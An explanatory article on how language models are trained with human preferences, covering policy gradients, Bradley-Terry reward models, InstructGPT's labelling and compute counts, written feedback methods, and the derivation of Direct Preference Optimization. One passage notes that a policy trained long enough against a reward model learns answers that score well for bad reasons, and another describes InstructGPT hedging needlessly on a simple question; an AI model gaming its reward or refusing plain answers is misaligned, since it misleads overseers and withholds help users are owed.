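# Reinforcement learning without a reward model, and the human data that RLHF needs: from InstructGPT to verifiable rewards

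## How language models are trained with rewards, and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to produce answers that people prefer. In the standard form, people compare several answers to the same question, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became the usual way to train chatbots after OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that work.

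The common complaint about RLHF is that it relies on human ratings, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls "costly, slow, and inconsistent". A reward model needs thousands of them. Newer methods drop the reward model, and some drop the human ratings as well. Whether these methods need fewer samples depends on what counts as a sample, and the literature uses the term for several different things.

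### From imitating text to earning a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (in print since July 2026), gives the example of a pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the same training on a much smaller collection of instructions with good answers, after which the model replies that the capital is Paris.

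Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update for every training stage in the same form, in which each token has a weight. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation. Their weight is always 1, so the model learns to copy every token of the example equally, good or bad. In reinforcement learning, the weight can be large, small or negative, and the model trains on text it writes itself.

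The model under training is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next token. In each round of training, the developers' software draws a batch of problems, the policy generates several attempts at each, and every attempt receives a score. An update then changes the policy's parameters, and the next round starts with the new policy. With 128 problems and 8 attempts at each, one round produces 1,024 attempts. These soon go stale because the update replaces the policy that generated them, so the next round needs new ones. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out that this constant regeneration is extra work that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do not require.

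The update itself is called a policy gradient. In outline it is

change in θ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

where x is the problem, y the attempt, θ the policy's parameters and πθ(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y when given x. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this attempt more probable. The factor A, the advantage, is the attempt's score minus the average score for the same problem. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a sum and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. The two right attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and become more probable, and the six wrong ones have −0.25 and become less so. Algorithms differ in how they obtain the average: PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, estimates it with a further neural network, while GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero,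 takes it from the other attempts at the problem.

The simpler algorithms give every token in an attempt the same advantage, so when an attempt reaches the right answer despite a muddled paragraph in the middle, training makes that paragraph more probable too. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, although generating the attempts takes just as much compute.

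### Turning comparisons into scores

It is easy to score the answer to a sum but hard to score a letter of condolence, and people are bad at giving such scores directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent numerical ratings, so the researchers asked them for comparisons instead.

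A reward model has to get from comparisons back to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from the results of their matches. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, and a single score means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

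The formula treats each answer as having one underlying quality and treats disagreement as noise around it. This is a convenient simplification, and the noise is large. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained against it for long enough can learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtract β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) from each attempt's score, where π is the policy, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

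### How much a yes or no can tell

Critics of reinforcement learning often argue in terms of information, so the unit needs a definition. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. When they are not equally likely, the average information in the answer is its entropy. If "yes" has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

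The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the probability of success p is 0.5. At p = 0.01, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success would then be worth 6.6 bits, but nearly every attempt fails, and a failure is worth about 0.014 bits because it was expected. Such a problem also often contributes nothing to the policy gradient, because every attempt in a round fails. This happens 92% of the time with eight attempts, and still about 53% of the time with 64.

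The formula applies to human preferences too. If one answer has a 73% chance of being preferred over the other, the comparison has an entropy of 0.84 bits. Entropy is the most useful information a comparison can carry, and it may carry far less. If two answers are equally good and a person picks one at random, the choice has an entropy of one bit but gives the reward model no information about quality.

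### What "sample" can mean

Papers in this field often claim sample efficiency, meaning that a model improves a lot per sample, but they count different things as samples. Sometimes a sample is a human label, one person's judgement that one answer is better than another. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), the "one sample" is a single training problem. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), a sample is one attempt at a problem. That paper compares two methods of choosing training problems. Both need about the same number of training steps, but the paper credits one with "superior sample efficiency" because it uses far fewer attempts.

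A method can use few samples when counted in one of these units and many when counted in another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on one question, about the pressure of wind on a sail. They copied the question 128 times to fill a batch and generated 8 attempts per copy, or 1,024 attempts per step. By step 1,400 the model had made more than 1.4 million attempts at the same question.

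The number of human labels can also differ from the number of attempts. For a task in which the model had to continue a passage in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices and let the policy make 2 million attempts, or 400 for each human choice. The purpose of a reward model is to let a small number of human judgements guide training over many more attempts.

How useful a given number of labels is also depends on when people supply them. In offline training, people judge answers from an earlier model once, before reinforcement learning starts. In online training, they keep judging answers from the current policy as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well for style, but on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the online policy 71% of the time. Anyone reporting a number of labels should therefore say whether they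 were collected offline or online.

The number of attempts doesn't determine how much computing a method needs either, because attempts vary so much in length. The style task asked for 24 tokens at a time, so 2 million attempts came to 48 million tokens. Attempts at the sail question could run to 3,072 tokens each, or up to 4.4 billion tokens in total by step 1,400. The sail question therefore took a similar number of attempts but may have produced about ninety times as much text. Generating longer answers also takes up a larger share of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time of a training step on ordinary outputs and 58% on longer chains of reasoning, and they cite other studies that put it at 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%.

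Training on fewer problems can require more computation. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, with either 5 or 64 attempts at each problem. The model learned faster per problem seen with 64 attempts, but with 5 it reached similar accuracy using much less computation, an advantage that was clearest on the harder problems. Final accuracy was about the same either way, so the better setting depends on whether problems or computing power are in shorter supply.

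### Doing without a reward model

"Reward-model-free" is no more precise than "sample". It covers methods with very different appetites for human work.

One approach learns directly from preferences. People compare answers as before, but the algorithm trains the policy on their choices, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its main advantage is that it needs fewer models than the standard pipeline with PPO. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues count four that the PPO pipeline keeps in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that estimates the average score. In its basic offline form, DPO also generates no new attempts during training. DPO does not by itself remove the need for human labels.

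Another approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program called a verifier to check the answer. The verifier compares the result of a calculation with a known answer, or runs code against tests, and the outcome serves as the reward. RLVR needs no preference labels, but it does need problems with known answers or tests, which a person or a program has to produce. According to the RLHF Book, many developers who use RLVR also switch off the KL penalty. A verifier can still give the wrong reward if its answer key is inaccurate. The key for the sail question gives 12.8, but the exact value rounds to 12.7, which the untrained model answered more than half the time, so a strict match against the key would mark the better answer wrong.

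The remaining option is an AI judge, a language model that receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. It can judge the letter of condolence as well as the sum, and no person has to look at each answer. People still write the instructions, and the judge's own training usually included human preferences. Lambert reports that AI judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of picking the better answer. Developers also use AI judges to label comparisons, then train an ordinary reward model on them. This saves human labels but still requires a reward model.

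In practice, developers combine these approaches. In the last stage of training its R1 model, DeepSeek used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

### What a training run uses up

Five counts make it possible to compare such different methods:

- Human judgements: the comparisons, rankings or ratings that people made for the training.
- Human-written problems or answers: prompts, example answers, answer keys and tests.
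- Attempts generated: every complete answer that the policy produced during training, including those that taught it nothing.
- Computation: hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or the number of arithmetic operations.
- Money: what the labels, the written material and the computing cost together.

All five leave out pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens of mostly human text, because every method starts from a pretrained model. They should include data used to prepare for the run itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on one question about a sail, but they chose it by first training the model for 500 steps on 1,209 problems and ranking the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. Counting that first run, they used 1,209 problems.

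Money is the only unit that can combine labels and computing time, but it is also the least stable, because the prices of both change from year to year. Some of the other counts are also missing for the leading commercial models, because their developers have not published full details of their training.

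## InstructGPT: how much human judgement the pipeline used

GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed to do what people asked. When researchers asked the largest version, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The training had three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

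| Step | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The customers were trying out OpenAI's models in the Playground, a web interface where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. A program could not have done the labellers' job, because about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or for ideas, such as ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Only about 18% were classification tasks or questions.

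### Label counts before InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first project to combine human comparisons with modern neural networks, and it needed few comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed the better behaviour, which took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

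With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots performed slightly better than when trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further, because the computing already cost about as much as the human time.

Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labellers read Reddit posts and chose between two summaries of each. They made 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours. The researchers trained reward models on smaller portions of the data, from 8,000 comparisons upwards, and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels would add about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points and required no extra labelling.

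### Demonstrations from 40 contractors

InstructGPT had to handle far more tasks than summarization. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how often candidates ranked answers the same way the researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

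People rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an initial model on the contractors' prompts and answers, released it in early 2021, and collected the instructions customers sent it. As a result, most of the demonstrations answer contractors' prompts, and most of the rankings cover answers to customers' prompts.

Labellers did less writing than the figure of 12,725 demonstrations suggests. They often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from it by varying which examples they included. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens on labellers' prompts, where half had 18 or fewer, and 88 on customers' prompts. Together with the 1,653 held back for validation, the demonstrations total roughly 620,000 tokens.

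Yet this small collection did better than much larger ones. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, but customers mostly wanted other kinds of tasks done.

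### Ranking four to nine answers at once

In the second step, a labeller saw four to nine answers to the same prompt. The labeller rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked all the answers. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

The researchers showed labelers four to nine answers at once to collect comparisons faster. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped.

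These pairs overlap heavily. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, a separate entry for A and C adds no information. Eight comparisons between neighbours fix the order of nine answers, and the other 28 follow from them. Each answer also appears in K − 1 pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained on each pair once, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples more closely but did worse on new ones. An answer from a set of nine could contribute to eight separate updates, as if the model had gone through the data eight times, and the model began to overfit after one pass. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same update. This also saved computing, because the network had to score each of the nine answers only once, instead of scoring two answers afresh for each of the 36 pairs.

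The reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( rθ(x, y_w) − rθ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, y_l the other answer in the pair, and rθ the score from a reward model with parameters θ. σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference between the two scores. E is the average over the labellers' comparisons. C(K,2) is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, and dividing by it keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

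Before averaging, a pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

All three sizes of InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have reached a slightly lower loss, but its training was unstable.

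### Training against the reward model

The third step needed no labels. The policy, which started as a supervised model trained on the demonstrations, received a customer's prompt and wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. PPO then adjusted the policy to increase

objective(φ) = E[ rθ(x, y) − β log( πφ(y | x) / πSFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log πφ(x) ]

where φ stands for the policy's parameters. The first average runs over customers' prompts x and the policy's own answers y. Its leading term, rθ(x, y), is the reward model's score.

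The next term is the KL penalty, which uses the supervised model πSFT as its reference. With β at 0.02, an answer loses 0.14 points if the policy is a thousand times more likely to write it than the supervised model is. This penalty is light, since a lead of 0.14 points gives only a 53% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. Human judges rated the results poorly when β was set to 0 or 2.

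The last term is averaged over ordinary pretraining text. It rewards the policy for continuing to assign that text high probability and does not depend on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues added it because early versions had become worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation. On the smallest model, making the KL penalty a hundred times stronger did not reverse the decline. Mixing in eight pretraining examples for every attempt, with the weight γ at 27.8, reversed much of it.

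PPO itself limits how far one update can go. Once an update has raised or lowered a token's probability by about 20%, pushing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. Each round used 512 attempts, and the whole run used 256,000, about eight for each prompt.

Labellers ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers for the training set of InstructGPT's reward model, roughly as many as the policy later produced under PPO. The policy made fewer than eight attempts for every ranking, compared with 400 for every human choice in Ziegler and colleagues' style task. It isn't clear that more attempts would have helped. When the researchers doubled the length of the PPO run for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on two reading tests fell slightly below GPT-3's.

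### The information in a ranking

Ouyang and colleagues report enough counts for a rough calculation of how much information the rankings held, though they did not estimate it themselves. K answers can be ranked in K! different orders, where K! means K × (K − 1) × … × 1. A ranking holds the most information, log2(K!) bits, when every order is equally likely beforehand. That maximum is 4.6 bits for four answers, which have 24 possible orders, and 18.5 bits for nine answers, which have 362,880.

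The mix of short and long rankings is unknown, so the total for 33,207 prompts is between about 150,000 and 610,000 bits. That is 19 to 77 kilobytes, at most the size of a small photograph. Counting every pair as a full bit would give 6 to 36 bits per prompt, which for the longest rankings is nearly double the true maximum.

The same arithmetic is a good argument for long rankings. A labeller who compares two answers supplies at most half a bit per answer read, while ranking four supplies at most 1.1 bits per answer and ranking nine at most 2.1. These ceilings don't account for the added difficulty of placing a ninth answer among eight others, compared with picking the better of two.

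### What disagreement takes away

On average, two labellers made the same choice in 72.6% of comparisons. How much information the comparisons contain depends on why labellers disagreed, so any estimate needs assumptions.

Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that neither is the favourite beforehand, and that every labeller picks the better one with the same probability q, making mistakes independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

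q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

and q is about 0.839. The information in such a choice is 1 − H(0.839), where H is the entropy from the previous section, and this comes to 0.36 bits instead of 1. If disagreement takes the same share from a whole ranking, the useful total falls to between 55,000 and 220,000 bits. The upper figure is generous. In a ranking of nine, many neighbours are close in quality, and labellers are most likely to swap those.

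The same 73% agreement could also arise if all labellers picked the same winner in 46% of pairs and chose at random in the other 54%. They would then agree on the 46% plus half of the remainder, and the average comparison would carry 0.46 bits.

The two stories imply similar amounts of information but very different limits on a reward model's accuracy. If labellers make independent mistakes, a perfect reward model would match a labeller's choice 84% of the time. If they sometimes toss a coin instead, it would match only 73%, because coin tosses are unpredictable. Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the fifth group. An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake. The models had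 a lot of room to improve if the first story is right, but almost none if the second is.

Most of the disagreement about summaries looks like error that more labels could average out. Stiennon and colleagues had several people label some of the comparisons. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If the disagreement had come from comparisons where labellers chose at random, a majority vote would have stayed at 72%. Independent mistakes would have raised it to about 78%, assuming the researchers made them as often as the labellers did. Differences of taste probably played a larger part in InstructGPT, because its prompts were more varied and sometimes controversial.

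### What the labels bought

The judges in the main tests were mostly the same contractors, who compared answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given an opening text designed to make it follow instructions.

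Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model, which had learned only from demonstrations, isolates the effect of the rankings. InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

To check whether the model had merely learned to please the 40 contractors whose data trained it, OpenAI hired others who had produced no training data. These new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original 40. They came from the same two companies, though, so the result is weak evidence of what the public would prefer.

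The labellers' instructions also changed between training and testing. Labellers put helpfulness first during training, but in the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. InstructGPT's win is somewhat more impressive because its reward model was trained on judgements made under the earlier instructions.

### Cheap beside pretraining, but too expensive to label twice

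Ouyang and colleagues describe the amount of computing needed for fine-tuning as modest. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. The two steps together used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. Since they also helped customers more than a hundredfold increase in model size, the researchers concluded that doing more of this kind of training was a better use of resources than building larger models.

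Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller, which the researchers attributed to cost. They also wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggested that labellers could instead edit answers or write criticisms of them.

These two readings are compatible, because almost any cost looks small next to that of pretraining. A developer who already has a pretrained model needs to know how much another hour of labelling would add, and the results on summaries suggest that each further hour adds less than the one before.

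Using one labeller per comparison was probably also the right way to spend a fixed budget. If labellers make independent mistakes at the rate estimated above, three labels on one pair yield about 0.7 bits in total, while single labels on three unrelated pairs yield 1.1. But with one label per pair, nobody can tell a mistake from a minority view. Ouyang and colleagues point out that repeated labels would show where labellers disagree, and that for text about a minority group, a developer might want to give more weight to labellers from that group.

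### Written feedback instead of comparisons

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed factors such as the density of the ball. The researchers suspected that their own instructions were to blame. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so cautious answers may have tended to win. A ranking records which answer won, but not that caution is appropriate for a question about medicine and unnecessary for one about a pumpkin.

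*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) proposed collecting written feedback instead of comparisons, on the grounds that each comparison conveys little about what people want. A model summarises a Reddit post, and a person writes a comment on what is wrong with the summary. The model then writes 20 revised versions, and a program picks the one whose meaning is closest to the comment. GPT-3 is trained to imitate the chosen revisions, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

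A model trained with only 100 comments, against Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons, wrote summaries that human judges preferred to Reddit users' own 51% of the time. The evidence is thin, though. The test covered 100 posts, and the researchers wrote the comments themselves. A model trained to imitate the uncorrected first drafts was preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 44% of the time. When judges compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on comments 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points.

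A larger experiment by the same group had less encouraging results. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators worked through 5,000 posts. For each post, the same person compared two summaries, commented on the main fault of a third and wrote an ideal summary. The three kinds of human work can therefore be compared. Results were again measured against human-written summaries, but the annotators' summaries were much better than the Reddit users' own, so the percentages are lower and not comparable with those of the year before.

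| What the model learned from, with 5,000 posts | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5% |
| Its own first drafts | 27.3% |
| Summaries written by annotators | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on annotators' comments | 31.3% |
| Comments and comparisons together | 50.8% |

The comments did better than the human-written summaries, but the lead is small given standard errors of 1.7 points on each figure. Comparisons alone did better than either. The researchers used them to train a reward model, had an existing model generate 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest score. This beat every model in the table that learned without comparisons, at every amount of data tested. Both this method and the combined method in the last row must generate 64 times as much text for each summary they deliver.

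With only 100 comments, the method now did worse than a model with no further training. Scheurer and colleagues attributed this to the comments, which came from many annotators and varied more than those the researchers wrote in 2022. If so, the earlier result depended a good deal on who wrote the comments.

Most of the improvement from revision needed no human input. When the researchers told the model to improve its draft without giving it a comment, judges preferred the new version to the draft 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when it had a comment. The comments did influence what the model changed. With a comment, and with a model choosing the best of five attempts, the revision fixed the main fault 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for a revision made without a comment.

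The critics are right that a comparison carries at most one bit while a sentence can carry many, but a model may not be able to use all of that information. In a test of deleting particular offensive words on request, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and a 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%, so in 2023 only the largest models could make much use of written instructions. Current models are far better at this, which strengthens the case for comments. But writing a comment takes longer than making a choice, and the experiment matched the methods by number of posts, so it doesn't show which is more useful per hour of a person's time. Using both gave the best result, which suggests that a model learns different things from comments and comparisons.

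### The five counts for InstructGPT

- Human judgements: 33,207 rankings of four to nine answers for training, and another 17,887 for validation. The judgements that went into the final tests come on top of these.
- Human-written problems or answers: 12,725 demonstrations for training and 1,653 for validation, plus the prompts, which labellers and customers wrote.
- Attempts generated: 256,000 in the PPO run, besides the 130,000 to 300,000 answers that labellers ranked for the training set.
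- Computation: 65 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and PPO at 175 billion parameters, or about 5.6 × 10^21 operations.
- Money: no published total. Ouyang and colleagues state only that the data and the computing, failed experiments included, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

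## Direct Preference Optimization: learning from preferences without a reward model

OpenAI used its labellers' rankings to train a reward model, whose scores then trained InstructGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. The paper's method, DPO, has the same goal as PPO, to maximise reward minus a KL penalty, but uses algebra to remove the reward from the problem.

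### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x, the goal is the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where r is the reward, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The average E runs over the policy's own answers y. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves the average of log( π / (π_ref · e^(r/β)) ). The denominator would itself be a policy if its values for all possible answers added up to 1. They add up to some other number, Z(x), and dividing by that number gives proper probabilities:

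π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when they are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^r gives 1.359, 2.217 and 0.2, which add up to Z = 3.776. Dividing each by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053.

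Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. PPO avoids computing it by sampling answers and improving the policy step by step.

### How the constant cancels

Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first two answers have log-ratios of log(0.360/0.5) = −0.33 and log(0.587/0.3) = 0.67. Adding log Z, which is 1.33, gives back their rewards of 1 and 2. The log-ratios already differ by 1, just as the rewards do, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference. So log Z, the constant that nobody can compute, cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

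Replacing π* with the policy under training, πθ, gives the DPO loss:

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( πθ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( πθ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

As before, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. This is the loss of an ordinary reward model, except that β times a log-ratio replaces the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the policy's implicit reward.

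### One preference pair in numbers

The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so programs work with its natural logarithm. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments. The table shows the start of training and two possible outcomes.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Implicit reward difference | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
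|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −40 | −38 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −38 | −41 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Both down | −41 | −46 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |

In the middle row, the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the difference is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The last row has the lowest loss even though the preferred answer has become less probable than at the start, because the DPO loss depends only on how much one answer's probability changes relative to the other's. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can therefore fit the labels better without writing better answers.

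As with a reward model, updates are largest for the pairs that the policy gets wrong. The update has a weight of 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the middle row, and it would be 0.62 if the implicit rewards favoured the rejected answer by 0.5. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting and simply raised the probability of preferred summaries and lowered that of rejected ones, the model repeated the word "when" over and over.

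β also determines how far the policy has to move. To predict a choice with 73% confidence at β = 0.1, the policy must make the preferred answer about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one. That sounds extreme, but over an answer of 100 tokens it amounts to about 10% per token.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, so the policy never receives a score for the text it generates. In its basic form, DPO is supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs.

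DPO still uses every preference label, so it could reduce the number needed only by learning more from each one. Early results suggested that it might.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with human-written ones, and PPO's won 26%. The PPO model had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use.

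### Why a reward model might still help

Algebraically, a reward model seems to add nothing. Both routes fit the same comparisons by maximum likelihood, making the observed choices as probable as possible. A reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and sampling more text from the policy cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two routes lead to equally good policies if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

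The experiments in the same paper gave a different result. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 summaries of each post written by the supervised model, and ran DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. GPT-4o judged the results against human-written summaries.

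| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% |
| The same, with a second pass over the data | 52.2% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by the reward model | 56.1% |
| DPO on the human comparisons, then on pairs chosen by the reward model | 59.3% |

The paper calls the last two methods online DPO, although a reward model, not a person, labels the new pairs. Neither method used additional human labels, so using the reward model made the existing ones more useful.

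The researchers think this is because judging can be simpler to learn than writing. It is easier to notice that a summary misses the point of a post than to write one that doesn't. If people's choices follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn that rule from relatively few labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labels but are best only under a complicated rule.

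This explanation depends on three assumptions. The true reward must be simpler than the best policy, and the policy network must be able to represent the best policy for each simple reward. Neural networks must also learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the networks are large enough to represent both. Reward models are often as large as the policy, and without this last assumption a reward model of that size would have no advantage.

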